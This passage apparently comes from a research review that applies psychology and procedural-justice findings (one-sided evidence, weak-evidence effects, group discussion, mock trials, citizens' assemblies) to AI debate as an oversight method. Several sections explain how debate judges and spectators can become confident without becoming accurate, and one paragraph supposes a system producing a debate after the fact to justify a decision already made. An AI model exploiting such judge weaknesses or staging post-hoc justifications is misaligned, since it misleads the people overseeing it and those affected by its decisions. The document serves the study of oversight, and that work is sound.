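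Users also had little to check the answers against. About 32% of the answers appealed to research, experts or another outside authority, but only 1.3% contained a written web address. Most of these conversations may therefore have lacked the sources that helped some of Kim and colleagues' participants catch wrong answers, although some platforms display sources in ways the records did not preserve.

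The records cannot show how disagreement between AI systems affects people, because each exchange involves only one assistant. They also don't record whether an answer was right, so when a user challenged one, either the assistant or the user could have been wrong. An AI model sorted the replies, and a human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of those it labelled as checking or challenging an answer. The reviewer did not measure how many such replies the model missed.

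Researchers mostly don't see users compare chatbots. A user who asks a second system the same question and gets a different answer may go back and dispute the first answer, or may accept either one without saying so. Biswas and Lin would see a challenge in the first case and perhaps nothing unusual in the second. To study how such disagreements affect people in everyday life, researchers would need to follow each person across several systems, ask how confident they were before and after, and find out later which answer was right.

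## What studies of human argument found about confidence and accuracy

Psychologists studied how people respond to other people's disputes long before AI systems could argue. Some of their experiments isolate factors that the AI experiments have not, such as the strength of the opposing case or whether a person has to explain a choice to someone else.

### Hearing one side or both

*On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence* (Brenner, Koehler and Tversky, 1996) reports the human experiments most like a comparison of consultancy with debate. In the first, 137 students read about six legal disputes, such as a union representative's lawsuit against a drugstore for false arrest. Some students, the "jurors", read both sides' arguments and voted for one side. The others read only one side's arguments or only the background. Everyone then guessed how many of 20 jurors had voted for the plaintiff,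 and gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the right number. A narrower range meant more confidence.

The researchers told the students repeatedly that the jurors had read both sides and that each student would see only one, chosen at random. The arguments added no facts to the background and were easy to predict from it. The students still leaned toward the side they had read. On average, students who saw only the plaintiff's arguments guessed 12.3 votes, those who saw only the defendant's guessed 9.5, and jurors guessed 11.3.

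Students who had read one side were also slightly more confident, giving ranges that averaged 10.4 votes, compared with 11.1 for jurors. But they were no more accurate. Their guesses missed by about 4.4 votes after the plaintiff's arguments and 3.6 after the defendant's, compared with 3.6 for jurors. Another 203 students watched actors deliver four-minute speeches as the two lawyers. Those who heard one side leaned toward it more strongly than students had in the written version, and their ranges were again narrower (7.9 votes compared with 8.6).

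This difference in confidence is less than one vote, and the students were predicting other students' opinions rather than the correct legal outcome. The difference is in the same direction as in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, where confidence rose more after consultancy than after debate.

Asking people about the other side's arguments removed much of their lean toward the side they had read. In another experiment, 149 students read one side of two disputes, and half of them first rated whether the other side's arguments would be weaker or stronger. This question reduced the gap in guesses between students who had read opposite sides from 7.1 votes to 2.7. The students expected the unseen arguments to be only slightly weaker, so their mistake was mostly a failure to think about those arguments. People who consult a single AI adviser could ask themselves the same question, although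 nobody has shown that it would help them as much.

The lean was largest when both sides had strong and equally persuasive arguments. Hearing the second side therefore matters most in close disputes.

### How a weak opponent can raise confidence

Hearing a second side can also make people surer of the first. In *When negative evidence increases confidence*, McKenzie, Lee and Chen (2002) ran four experiments on people who heard two sides of a dispute. A weak case often made listeners more confident that the opposing side was correct, even though other people had judged that it gave its own side a little support. This was more likely when the first case had been strong. The researchers propose that listeners compare each case with a demanding standard, which can shift, and count a case against its own side if it falls short.

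The effect can also occur without an opponent. Brown University (2011) described research by Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman in which people made forecasts after reading weak evidence. One question mentioned a Senate bill that offered a $250 tax credit to buyers of hybrid or electric cars. Weak evidence for a forecast could make people think it less likely than if they had read no evidence. This looks like a mistake, because a small tax credit does not make people less likely to buy such cars. One explanation is that people focus on the weak cause they have just read about and forget other possible causes.

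The same reaction can be reasonable when the evidence comes from an advocate. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, tested this with a game in which two contestants can see five sticks, each between one and nine inches long. One contestant wins if the judge decides the sticks average more than five inches, and the other wins if the judge decides they average less. Each may show the judge one stick. A six-inch stick, taken at face value, suggests that the sticks are long. But if the first contestant shows it because it is the longest of the five, the other four are no longer than six inches, and the average is probably below five.

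Before judging, the 723 participants said which stick they expected each contestant to show first. About two thirds expected the most favorable one. When they saw a weak stick, their average rating was 34.7, on a scale where 50 was neutral and lower numbers went against the contestant who showed it. The rest expected contestants to hold something back, and their average rating was 50.1. Barnett and colleagues did not control what people expected, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how attentive they were.

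The people who became suspicious may not have been suspicious enough. If each stick is equally likely to be any whole number of inches long, and the longest of the five is six inches, the chance that they average more than five inches is under 3%, far below a rating of 34.7.

Whether a judge should respond this way to a weak AI debater depends on why its case is weak. If the debater searched thoroughly and found little, its answer is probably wrong. If it is bad at arguing about the subject, or reached its word limit, its weak case is poor evidence for the other answer. Anyone who wanted the public to accept an answer could also exploit the effect by choosing an unskilled opponent, and spectators would have trouble telling an unskilled debater from a capable one with no good arguments available.

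### Messages that raise and answer objections

A single speaker can produce a similar contrast by raising objections and answering them. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (O'Keefe, 2002) summarizes a 1999 meta-analysis, which statistically combined many experiments comparing such messages with ones that ignored the other side. Across 42 studies, messages that refuted objections were more persuasive, with an average correlation of 0.08. If half of the audience accepted a message overall, about 54% of people who read the refutations would accept it, compared with 46% of those who did not. Across 65 other studies, messages that mentioned objections without answering them were slightly less persuasive than one-sided ones, with a correlation of −0.05.

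The average advantage of presenting both sides is small and unreliable. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, pooled all 107 comparisons, with 20,111 participants, and found an average correlation of almost zero. They estimated that a new study's result would probably fall between −0.28 and 0.27, so presenting both sides could make a message noticeably more persuasive in some settings and noticeably less in others. Nearly all of the 30 kinds of message design choice they reviewed were similarly unpredictable.

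These studies are relevant to systems like ED2D, which show readers a verdict along with the losing team's arguments and the replies to them. Such a display is much like a single message that raises objections and refutes them. Research on human messages suggests that it would, on average, persuade people only slightly more than a one-sided AI explanation. It might also affect trust, since the 1999 analysis found that, outside advertising, audiences considered speakers who refuted objections more credible.

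None of this depends on whether the message is true. However, O'Keefe describes a finding that good arguments gain a larger advantage over bad ones when the audience thinks harder, for instance because the topic affects them personally. A judge who has to reach a decision may therefore respond more to the quality of the arguments than a half-listening spectator does.

### Reading both sides with an opinion already formed

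The best-known experiment on reading both sides of a controversy suggests that doing so can strengthen people's existing opinions. In 1979, Lord, Ross and Lepper had supporters and opponents of the death penalty read one study in its favor and one against it. According to Edwards (1996), participants also read criticisms of each study and rebuttals, as in a debate. The two groups ended up further apart than they began. Edwards traces this to the fact that people tended to find the study that supported their own view more convincing.

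Later researchers found this outcome less often. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) separated two changes that the earlier work had combined. Some people moved from a moderate opinion to an extreme one, which is real polarization, but this was infrequent. Others moved from neutral to moderate. The researchers also argue that thinking about the topic, rather than the mixed evidence itself, changes people's attitudes in these experiments.

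The second kind of change matters for spectators of AI debates, who may start with no opinion. If thinking about a question can give people an opinion, some spectators would become more confident even after a debate whose arguments contained no useful information. An experimenter could test this by asking one group to think about the question for as long as another group spends reading the debate. None of the AI debate experiments described above included a group that only thought about the question.

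### Confidence that rises when accuracy does not

Talking with others can also make people more confident. Heath and Gonzalez (1995), in *Interaction with others increases decision confidence*, had people discuss a decision with others and then make the final choice alone. In two studies of sports predictions, the conversations raised confidence but did not improve accuracy, calibration, or people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

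Heath and Gonzalez doubted that people use such conversations mainly to collect information. If they did, strong disagreement would make them change their choice or at least become less confident in it. In the studies of dilemmas about whether to take a risk, people whose companions all disagreed with them still often did neither. The researchers suggest that people become more confident because a conversation makes them explain their choice. In a third study, people who built a case for their own position without talking to anyone also became more confident.

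The judges Rahman and colleagues recruited for their AI debate experiments had to justify their answers in writing, which may have raised their confidence regardless of what the AI systems argued. This effect would not easily explain why confidence was better calibrated after debate than after consultancy, because judges wrote justifications in both. But it suggests that spectators, who don't have to explain anything, could gain less confidence than judges do.

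Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, asked people to list reasons for and against each of two answers before choosing one and estimating the probability that it was right. This made their confidence more realistic. A follow-up experiment traced the improvement to the reasons against the chosen answer, since listing only supporting reasons did not help. A debate gives the judge reasons against both answers, but it is unclear whether reading those reasons works as well as thinking of them oneself.

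More information can have the same effect as more talk. In *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (2008), Tsai, Klayman and Hastie report three studies in which confidence increased more than accuracy as people received more relevant information. Participants in one of the studies were college football experts who predicted the results of games, according to The Health Care Blog's *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (2011). Tsai and colleagues suggest that people do not allow for their limited ability to combine many facts. A long AI debate may have the same problem, since each speech gives the judge more to combine.

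Some information makes people's predictions worse without their noticing. *The illusion of knowledge* (2007) reports a betting experiment in which sports fans earned less money when they knew the teams' names, but still believed the names had helped them.

Extra information does not always raise confidence. Brenner and colleagues compare two older lines of research and conclude that confidence depends mainly on how well the available information fits together. In Oskamp's 1965 study, people received mostly consistent information and grew more confident as they got more of it, but their accuracy hardly changed. When Peterson and Pitz gave people conflicting facts about baseball teams, such as good pitching and poor hitting, people generally became less certain how many games a team would win.

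By this account, a debate should raise confidence less than a single adviser does, because its arguments conflict. It should not raise confidence at all if the judge keeps the conflict in mind. But in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, confidence rose by about 10 points. Judges may settle the conflict by choosing a winner, after which the remaining arguments seem to fit together.

### Agreement among other people's opinions

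People often treat agreement as a sign of accuracy, even when the agreement has another cause. In *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision*, Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009) asked people to revise their calorie estimates for foods after seeing other people's estimates. Some participants saw estimates that the researchers had drawn independently, while others saw estimates that agreed with each other because the researchers had picked ones close to the participant's own first estimate. Participants were more accurate with the independent estimates but more confident with the ones that agreed.

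A person who guesses 300 calories and then reads 290, 310 and 305 has learned almost nothing if somebody chose those numbers because they were close to 300. Estimates of 200, 450 and 500 are more useful, because their average may correct the first guess, but they are more unsettling. Yaniv and colleagues think people undervalue independent opinions when these conflict, and put some faith in agreement even when it is spurious. Their work is the clearest human evidence that seeing agreement can increase confidence and reduce accuracy at the same time. The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues did not settle the effect on confidence.

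Disagreement usually lowers confidence. In *Confidence in Aggregation of Expert Opinions*, Budescu and Rantilla (2000) had people combine forecasts from several advisers and found that people were less confident when the forecasts were further apart. Koriat (2018) describes a similar pattern in research on groups, where people tend to feel uncertain when they differ from the others and surer when they agree. Tsuchiya and Baba found the same effect with panels of AI advisers.

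In all of these studies, advisers gave separate opinions and did not argue for a verdict. A person who receives three different forecasts can average them and remain unsure, but a debate judge has to pick a side. The finding that disagreement lowers confidence may therefore not apply by the end of a debate.

### When discussion finds the right answer

Conversation improves accuracy more when people can check the arguments. Suppose Paul is looking at Linda and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Many people think they cannot tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married, but a person who hears this argument can see that it works.

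In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014), Trouche, Sander and Mercier gave people arguments against their own answers to problems whose solutions can be shown to be correct. Many switched to the right answer, and hardly any to a wrong one. The most confident people were as likely to change their minds as the least confident. When people then solved such problems in groups, the member with the right answer nearly always persuaded the others, even if someone else had been more confident.

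This is strong evidence for the premise of AI debate, but only on questions whose answers people can verify once someone explains them. Jones and colleagues found that an AI assistant was about equally persuasive on either side of questions that students were unsure about. Some of those questions were about general facts, and people can't verify an unfamiliar fact just by thinking about an argument for it.

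Discussion can also help people estimate quantities, where no one can prove an answer. In four studies, Minson and colleagues (2011) had people make estimates in pairs. Exchanging numbers made the estimates more accurate, but reaching a joint estimate by discussion helped more. People gave too little weight to their partner's estimates, especially those far from their own. They yielded more, and became more accurate, when they asked about their partner's reasons than when they explained their own. This fits Heath and Gonzalez's suggestion that explaining a choice makes people surer of it.

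One group in these studies, long-term dance partners, did not predict their performance scores more accurately after talking. Both partners tended to be too optimistic, and talking could not correct an error they shared. Shared errors are also the main concern about two copies of one AI model debating each other.

Pairs can lose their accuracy advantage by being too confident. The Association for Psychological Science's *Two Heads Are Not Always Better Than One* describes another study by Minson, in which people made estimates alone or in pairs and could then revise them after seeing other people's. After the revisions, the pairs were no longer more accurate than people working alone. They would have been significantly more accurate if they had given way to the outside estimates, but they were too confident to do so.

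Whether discussion helps can depend on what most people already believe. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) formed imaginary pairs from people who had answered alone, and for each question took the answer of whoever was more confident. This method was more accurate than the better member of the pair on questions that most people get right, but less accurate than the worse member on questions that most people get wrong. Koriat argues that confidence reflects how widely people share an answer rather than whether it is right. For example, many people are sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia, so the more confident person in a pair could easily be the one who is wrong.

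Koriat (2015) then had real pairs discuss their answers to visual and general knowledge questions. After discussion, the real pairs did even better than the imaginary pairs on questions most people get right, and even worse on questions most people get wrong, possibly because they exchanged arguments as well as levels of confidence.

This fits the detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which convincing false leads may have made confidence a poor guide to accuracy. If debate raises confidence on both kinds of question, it may help people on most questions but make them more sure of their mistakes on the rest.

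### Disputes that the public watches

People who watch a public dispute also form an opinion of those arguing. In *Public Perceptions of Expert Disagreement*, Dieckmann, Johnson and colleagues (2017) asked people why experts might disagree. The possible reasons included bias, incompetence, and the complexity and randomness of the world. People with weaker numerical and reasoning skills were more inclined to blame incompetence, while those with stronger skills were more inclined to cite complexity and randomness.

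People who think experts disagree because they are incompetent may trust them less in future, but people who think they disagree because the subject is complicated can keep their trust and become less sure of the answer. Neither explanation fits two AI systems that disagree because they were assigned sides. Telling spectators that the sides were assigned might prevent both mistakes, but the study of human experts did not test this.

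The manner of a dispute can matter as much as its content. For *The New Videomalaise*, Mutz and Reeves (2005) had actors play politicians in two versions of televised debates, one polite and the other rude, with interruptions and raised voices. People who watched the rude version trusted politicians and the political system less than people who watched the polite one. Since both versions contained the same disagreements, the rudeness must have caused the difference.

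AI debaters are usually polite, so this effect may matter little for them. The more useful lesson is that watching a disagreement does not have to reduce trust in the people taking part. But the experiment measured trust in politics, not whether viewers reached the right conclusion. Studies of courts have examined more directly whether people accept a decision because both sides were heard.

### Watching, judging and taking part

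The studies of one-sided evidence, weak opponents, added information and televised argument all concern people who read or watch. The studies of conversation, and most of the evidence that arguing produces right answers, concern people who take part. A debate judge is partly in each position, because the judge must decide but usually does not have to defend a position against the debaters. Judges who question the debaters, as they could in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, are closer to the people in Minson's study who asked about their partners' reasons.

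Having to choose a side may not change confidence by itself. Brenner and colleagues gave 54 students both sides of their six disputes and had half of them vote before predicting the jurors' votes. The ranges were 8.8 votes wide in both groups. This is some evidence that results from judges could apply to spectators, but the experiment was small, and voting for a side takes less effort than explaining the choice.

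Studies of human argument often assign people a side too. In experiments reviewed by Spamann (2024), people investigated a university disciplinary case on behalf of one side, or sketched the arguments in a criminal case as an intern for the prosecution or the defense. Engel and Glöckner (2014), in *Role-Induced Bias in Court*, suggest that people with such a role fit the evidence into a coherent story that favors their side, partly without realizing it. Advocates can therefore come to sincerely believe in the side they were assigned, so their confidence, like that of Prasad and Nguyen's AI debaters, may reveal little about which side is right.

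A more serious difference is that the people in these studies usually knew different things. The pairs who improved their estimates could do so because one person knew something the other did not. Two copies of a model have the same information unless the designers give them different documents or tools.

The listeners in the study by McKenzie and colleagues heard cases that other people had already recognized as weak. A language model can write a poor argument as fluently and confidently as a good one, and a judge who does not notice the weakness will not count it against that side. This could help a true answer that was argued badly, but it could also help a false one by hiding one of the better signs that its defender had found nothing to support it.

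## Whether adversarial procedures make decisions acceptable to the public

Courts need people to accept decisions they disagree with, since at least one party is usually disappointed. If people treated AI debate the same way, they might accept the result even if the debate had not made anyone's judgment more accurate.

Perceived legitimacy, the only kind that experiments can measure, depends on whether people believe a decision deserves acceptance. Normative legitimacy depends on whether it does deserve acceptance, for instance because the people who made it had the authority to do so and gave those affected a real hearing. Either kind can exist without the other. For example, if a government rigs an election and nobody notices, the result has perceived legitimacy but not normative legitimacy.

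### Mock trials with investigators or advocates

Research on procedural justice began in the early 1970s with the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker. They compared two ways of settling a dispute. In an adversary procedure, an advocate for each side presents evidence to a neutral decision maker. In an inquisitorial procedure, the decision maker or a single investigator gathers the evidence.

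In one of Thibaut and Walker's experiments, people played parties accused of illegal business espionage. The researchers led some to believe they were guilty and others that they were innocent, and told the rest nothing. Each party then went through an adversary or an inquisitorial trial, which ended in a verdict of guilty or not guilty. Both the parties and the observers favored the adversary trial, according to Diamond and Zeisel's 1977 review of Thibaut and Walker's book.

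*Procedure and Outcome Effects on Reactions to Adjudicated Resolution of Conflicts* (1980) examined whether the trial procedure also changes what people think of the verdict. The researchers led 111 male students to believe they were charged with wrongdoing that they knew they had not committed. After an adversary or a nonadversary trial, each student heard that he had been found innocent or guilty. The students thought the adversary procedure was fairer, and they also considered its verdicts fairer, more satisfying, less biased and more accurate.

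The accuracy ratings are the most relevant to AI debate. The researchers assigned the verdicts, so the adversary trials were no more accurate than the others. The students also knew the truth about their own conduct, whereas spectators of a debate usually don't know the right answer. Even so, the procedure affected how accurate they thought the verdict was.

LaTour (1978), in *Determinants of Participant and Observer Satisfaction With Adversary and Inquisitorial Modes*, tried to find out which features of an adversary trial people like. He compared four procedures, each of which added one feature to the one before:

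| Procedure | Attorneys | Attorney works for the defendant | Defendant chooses the attorney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single investigator | One | No | No |
| Double investigator | Two | No | No |
| Assigned adversary | Two | Yes | No |
| Choice adversary | Two | Yes | Yes |

The defendants were 99 male students who believed they were innocent. Those whose procedure had all three features were significantly more satisfied than those with a single investigator, but those whose procedure had fewer features were not. Satisfaction with guilty verdicts followed the same pattern. Diamond and Zeisel, describing what appears to be the same research, report that each feature increased defendants' satisfaction equally. Both accounts can be right if each feature increased satisfaction slightly and only the combined increase was significant.

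The 124 observers responded differently. They were more satisfied with the procedure when there was a second attorney, but their satisfaction did not depend significantly on whether the attorney worked for the defendant or who had chosen the attorney. LaTour thought both groups were probably responding to how much opportunity a procedure gave for presenting evidence. Observers who see two attorneys may assume that both sides had this opportunity, without asking who the attorneys worked for.

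People may also like adversary procedures because they give the weaker side a chance. *Procedure* (LaTour, Houlden and colleagues, 1976) describes an earlier experiment in which some people knew the available evidence favored them, others knew it favored their opponent, and the rest did not know which side it would favor. All three groups preferred the adversary procedure to the alternatives, but investigator-led procedures were more popular with people who had the evidence on their side than with people who had it against them. Those who did not know which side the evidence would favor preferred procedures they thought helped the disadvantaged side, as long as both sides could be heard.

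People can have this preference without believing that adversary procedures find the truth. The preference is still compatible with wanting the truth, because the available evidence can support the wrong conclusion. An innocent person with no alibi, for example, has good reason to want an advocate.

### How widely the courtroom results apply

Diamond and Zeisel thought the experiments exaggerated the difference between adversarial and inquisitorial systems. They considered some of the inquisitorial trials parodies. In one, the judge learned about the case only by questioning the parties and stopped when he felt he knew enough. In real European courts, lawyers oppose each other, propose most of the evidence and may question witnesses after the judge has finished. The experiments therefore show that students prefer having an advocate to having none, but provide less evidence about which existing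 legal system people would prefer.

Students in England, France and Germany also chose the adversary procedure when the researchers offered them a choice, so Americans' familiarity with it is not the only reason for the preference. Lind, Huo and Tyler (1994) describe the differences between American and Western European students in the early studies as minor.

The results from Asia are more mixed. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005), a review of three decades of this research, reports that people in Asian countries tend to divide their support between adversarial procedures and mediation, in which a third person helps the parties reach their own agreement. One explanation is that open confrontation is less welcome in societies that emphasize harmony.

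Having a say, which researchers call voice, is more widely popular than adversary procedure. Voice matters more to people who dislike aloofness in the powerful, an attitude more common in the United States and Germany than in China or Mexico. MacCoun also reports that people rate inquisitorial procedures more favorably when the parties are allowed to speak. People may therefore value adversary trials more for the chance to be heard than for the contest between advocates.

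### Why people value a hearing

Thibaut and Walker argued that a hearing appeals to people because it gives them control over the process, meaning influence over what evidence and arguments the decision maker hears. They distinguished this from control over the decision, which the parties to a trial give up. On this account, the parties value a hearing because it improves their chances of a good result.

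The psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler proposed that people also learn from a hearing how a group and its authorities regard them. Someone who listens politely treats the speaker as a member whose views count. People might value being treated this way even if the hearing doesn't improve their chances of a favorable outcome.

New Jersey's attempt to clear a backlog of car accident cases in the 1980s showed how much people want a hearing. The state required arbitration, a quick and informal hearing, for claims of up to $15,000, expecting it to replace trials. But few of these cases had ever reached trial, and the hearings mostly replaced private settlements, which fell from 92% to 45% of cases. Cases also took longer to finish. In surveys, both plaintiffs and defendants rated telling their side as more important than winning or keeping costs down.

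People may say that they care more about being heard than about winning because it sounds better. Lind, Kanfer and Earley tested the two explanations more directly in a 1990 experiment, which MacCoun describes in detail. Students had to do a task, and the experimenter decided how much work they would be expected to complete. He treated three groups differently:

- One group had no opportunity to comment.
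- A second group heard a demanding but tentative plan and gave their opinions. The experimenter then announced a final plan closer to what they wanted.
- A third group heard that the decision was final. The experimenter invited their opinions anyway, listened, and calmly repeated his original decision.

The second group rated the procedure fairest. The third group knew from the experimenter that their opinions could not change the decision, but they still rated the procedure significantly fairer than the group that had no say did. This is strong evidence that people value a hearing for more than its effect on the decision.

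The experiment does not entirely rule out the control explanation, because students in the third group also felt they had more control than those who had no say. They may have liked the hearing partly because it gave them a false sense of influence. The higher ratings in the second group are also hard to interpret, because those students got an easier plan as well as a real hearing.

Hildreth, Moore and Blader (2014), however, found in *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice* that having a say leads people to expect the result they want. In field experiments on group decisions, voting and discussion each made a decision seem more legitimate than a procedure with neither. The researchers attributed both effects to how much influence people felt they had, and found no sign that the quality of the decision played a part.

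Neither explanation applies directly to spectators, who have no case to win and receive no respectful attention. But the observers in Thibaut and Walker's experiments also preferred adversary trials. They may have imagined themselves as the defendant, or thought that a decision maker who hears two sides will know more.

### Whether procedure matters more than the result

People sometimes act on how fair they think a procedure is. Lind and colleagues studied civil cases that federal courts in nine American states had sent to nonbinding arbitration, after which a party could accept the award or insist on a trial. MacCoun reports that the decision to accept was more than twice as strongly associated with the perceived fairness of the procedure as with the size of the award.

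But a party's opinion of a procedure can depend on the result. People who lose may remember the arbitrator as more hurried and less attentive than people who win do. Researchers have to vary the procedure and the result separately to find out how much the procedure itself matters.

Political scientists ran 27 experiments in Sweden to compare how much the outcome of a decision and the procedure behind it affect people's willingness to accept it. In 18 of them, people read about a decision such as whether to ban religious symbols in local schools. The researchers varied what was decided and how, for example whether voters, politicians or experts made the decision. In the other nine, school classes received an average of about $290 and had to either donate it to Doctors Without Borders or spend it on a celebration. Getting the preferred result consistently raised people's willingness to accept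 the decision about twice as much as the better procedure did.

The procedure affects acceptance less than the result does because it works indirectly, by changing how fair people think the procedure is. Suppose a better procedure raises a person's fairness rating by 2 points, and each extra point raises acceptance by half a point. Acceptance then rises by 1 point. If a welcome result raises the fairness rating by the same 2 points, and also raises acceptance by 2 points directly, acceptance rises by 3 points in total. Fairness ratings can therefore predict acceptance well even when changing the procedure raises acceptance only a little. In 25 of the 27 Swedish experiments, people thought the procedure was significantly fairer when they liked the result.

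Some changes in procedure did not significantly affect how fair a decision process seemed or whether people accepted the decision. In the experiment by Mutz and Reeves, rude televised debates reduced trust in politicians. In Sweden, however, a spiteful public discussion before a decision did not make the process seem significantly less fair than a calm one. In another experiment, 1,001 Swedish adults read about a local decision on whether to ban begging. Their acceptance of the decision did not depend significantly on whether a referendum or the local council had made it.

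The Swedish experiments did not compare adversary hearings with inquisitorial ones. Most participants were high school students, and the decisions affected whole groups rather than one accused person. A fair procedure might also build trust in an authority across many decisions, which an experiment with a single decision cannot detect.

According to MacCoun, a review of 45 studies found that a fair procedure usually makes more difference to people who get a bad result than to people who get a good one. A fair procedure may therefore matter a good deal to those who lose, even if it matters less than the result overall.

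A fair procedure does less to make a decision acceptable to people who feel sure of the right answer. In one experiment by Skitka and Houston, people with independent evidence that a defendant was innocent considered a conviction unfair however fair the trial had been. This is hard to reconcile with the 1980 experiment, in which the procedure still influenced students who knew they were innocent, and MacCoun considers the limits of the effect unclear. If Skitka and Houston's result applies to AI debate, the format will do little to make people accept a decision they know is wrong, and will have more influence on people who have no way to check.

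### Citizens' assemblies and the people outside them

Most people would learn of a decision reached by AI debate only after it was made. Political scientists have studied a similar situation with mini-publics, which include citizens' assemblies and smaller bodies of the same kind. In a mini-public, randomly selected ordinary people hear from experts, discuss an issue and make recommendations. Researchers study whether this process makes the decision more acceptable to people who did not take part.

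*Mini-publics, lack of representativeness, and legitimacy beliefs* reports a survey experiment with 1,308 people in which a mini-public whose members resembled the population could make the decision process seem substantially more legitimate. Even a small bias in who took part greatly reduced this gain, and a larger bias could eliminate it. People who don't take part seem to want members who could represent them. AI debaters do not represent anyone in this sense, so AI debate may have to earn acceptance in some other way.

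Knowing that a panel heard both sides may not make people trust it more. *Do Voters Trust Deliberative Minipublics?* describes survey experiments about panels in three US states that study a ballot measure and report to voters. On average, people were unsure about the panels or inclined to distrust them, and learning about specific design features did not make the panels seem more legitimate. One result suggested that people trusted a panel less when they knew it had heard balanced testimony from partisans.

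This is the opposite of what we would expect from the courtroom observers' preference for two attorneys. It is only one result and may be due to chance. But the difference could be real, because people expect a defendant to have a lawyer, while partisan testimony to a citizens' panel may look like an attempt to influence neutral people. If an official announces that two AI systems argued both sides of a policy, the public could react either way.

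Public trust in a panel may depend more on what it concluded than on how it worked. In an experiment based on a citizens' jury on climate policy in Finland, reading the jury's recommendations and reasons increased trust in it, but information about how the process was designed did not. If this also holds for AI debate, a short statement of the winning reasons could increase public trust as much as knowing that a debate took place.

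A mini-public might also do harm if the government ignores its recommendations, as it is usually free to do. Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022) point out in *Scaling Up?* that earlier experiments had not covered the damage this might do to public opinion. An authority that published an AI debate and then overruled its result would run a similar risk.

### Acceptance won by appearances

If procedure can make people accept decisions, it can also make them accept bad ones. MacCoun discusses this under the Marxist term "false consciousness", people's failure to see how the institutions they live under work against them. He worries that authorities can offer courtesy and a chance to speak instead of a fair result, because these are easier to provide.

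He describes a case in which the lawyers had agreed on a settlement, but the plaintiff's lawyer warned that the client might refuse it because she wanted her day in court. The judge put on his robe, took her into an empty courtroom and had her sit in the witness chair. She told her story and then agreed to the settlement.

The case does not show that anyone cheated her. The settlement may have been fair, and she may only have wanted to tell an official what happened. The objection applies if she thought the judge was weighing her testimony, because the robe and the witness chair would then have misled her. If she understood that the terms would stay the same, she made an informed choice.

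MacCoun suggests that researchers can investigate this without first agreeing on what justice requires, by comparing what people believe about a procedure with how it actually works. In the 1990 experiment, students who spoke after the decision felt they had more control than those who never spoke, although neither group had any. Researchers can tell that this belief was false without judging whether the workload was fair.

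There is also a case for procedures that help people accept decisions, because most disputes have a loser, and a society in which losers accept the result can settle its conflicts peacefully. MacCoun regards the desire for voice and dignity as both a source of cooperation and a weakness that others can exploit. But the case for these procedures is much stronger when they give the losing side a real chance to win.

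### What an AI debate offers the people affected

The courtroom and citizens' assembly experiments all involved human decision makers, so applying them to AI debate requires some guesswork. Suppose an agency wants to know whether a woman with a back injury can still work, because her disability benefit depends on it. One AI system argues that she can and another that she cannot, and an official decides. The second system defends the answer she wants, but she did not choose that system and cannot tell it about the days when she is unable to stand. If it overlooks her best evidence, she cannot correct it.

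This debate clearly has only the first of the three features that LaTour tested, two advocates. That feature alone pleased his observers but not his defendants. The public might therefore consider the debate fair while the woman does not, and a public opinion survey would not reveal her objection.

The agency could give her the missing features by letting her choose a debater, supply it with evidence and answer the other side. But her debater would then have an advocate's usual incentive to hide facts that hurt her case. At lower cost, the agency could have a single AI system interview her before it advises the official. She might prefer the interview to a debate between two systems that never consult her, since people rate even inquisitorial procedures more favorably when they can speak.

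Many of the questions that researchers propose for AI debate, such as whether a computer program contains a bug, don't involve anyone who needs a lawyer. For these questions, fairness to the debaters matters only if it helps the judge find the right answer.

Thibaut and Walker themselves doubted that adversary procedures were best for questions of fact. *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure* summarizes their 1978 theory, which separates "cognitive conflicts", over what is true, from "conflicts of interest", over who should get what. They recommended inquisitorial procedures for the first kind and adversary procedures for the second. AI debate applies an adversary procedure to cognitive conflicts.

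Their experiments gave some support to this advice. When each party had its own representative, the decision maker received a more distorted picture of the evidence than when a neutral investigator collected the facts. But another experiment showed an advantage of adversary presentation. The researchers first read some people a series of cases that inclined them to consider a certain kind of action unlawful. Everyone then heard 25 facts suggesting that the action in a new case was lawful and 25 suggesting that it was not. The earlier cases influenced verdicts less when two opposed presenters gave the facts than when one person gave them all.

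MacCoun finds the two kinds of conflict hard to distinguish in practice. The woman's case is partly about the factual question of whether she can work and partly about her interest in the money. A debate could help the official judge the facts accurately but deny her a hearing, or it could satisfy her but leave the official with a distorted picture of the evidence.

It also matters whether the debate comes before the decision. In ED2D, the fact-checking system described earlier, the agents debate before the AI judges give a verdict. Another system could decide first and generate a debate afterwards to explain its decision, and readers could not tell from the transcript alone which came first. The public would then be in much the same position as the students whose opinions the experimenter invited after his decision was final, except that he told the students it was final.

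Researchers could test whether debate makes decisions more acceptable by describing the same benefit decisions to different groups. One group would read a single AI system's reasons, another a debate between two systems, and a third a debate in which the claimant had instructed one side. Half of the decisions in each group would be wrong. Claimants and onlookers would rate how fair and accurate each decision seemed and say whether they would accept it. If the debates raised acceptance of wrong decisions as much as of right ones, people would be accepting decisions because there had been a debate, not because it had helped them recognize good ones.

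## What the findings mean for oversight by AI debate

How much harm a misled judge can do depends on what the debate is for, and a debate that works well for one purpose can work badly for another. When developers use debates to train an AI system, the judge's verdict becomes the system's reward, and the judge's confidence may not matter. When they use a debate to check an answer before acting on it, the judge's confidence may decide whether the answer passes. When an agency publishes a debate to reassure the public, spectators' trust in the result is what matters.

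### Training with debate

In training, a judge's wrong verdict rewards a bad answer or withholds reward from a good one. The judge's confidence matters only if developers give more weight to confident verdicts. The research agenda of the UK government's AI Security Institute lists whether to do this as an open question. If they did, a judge who was 90% sure of a wrong answer would do more damage than one who was 60% sure.

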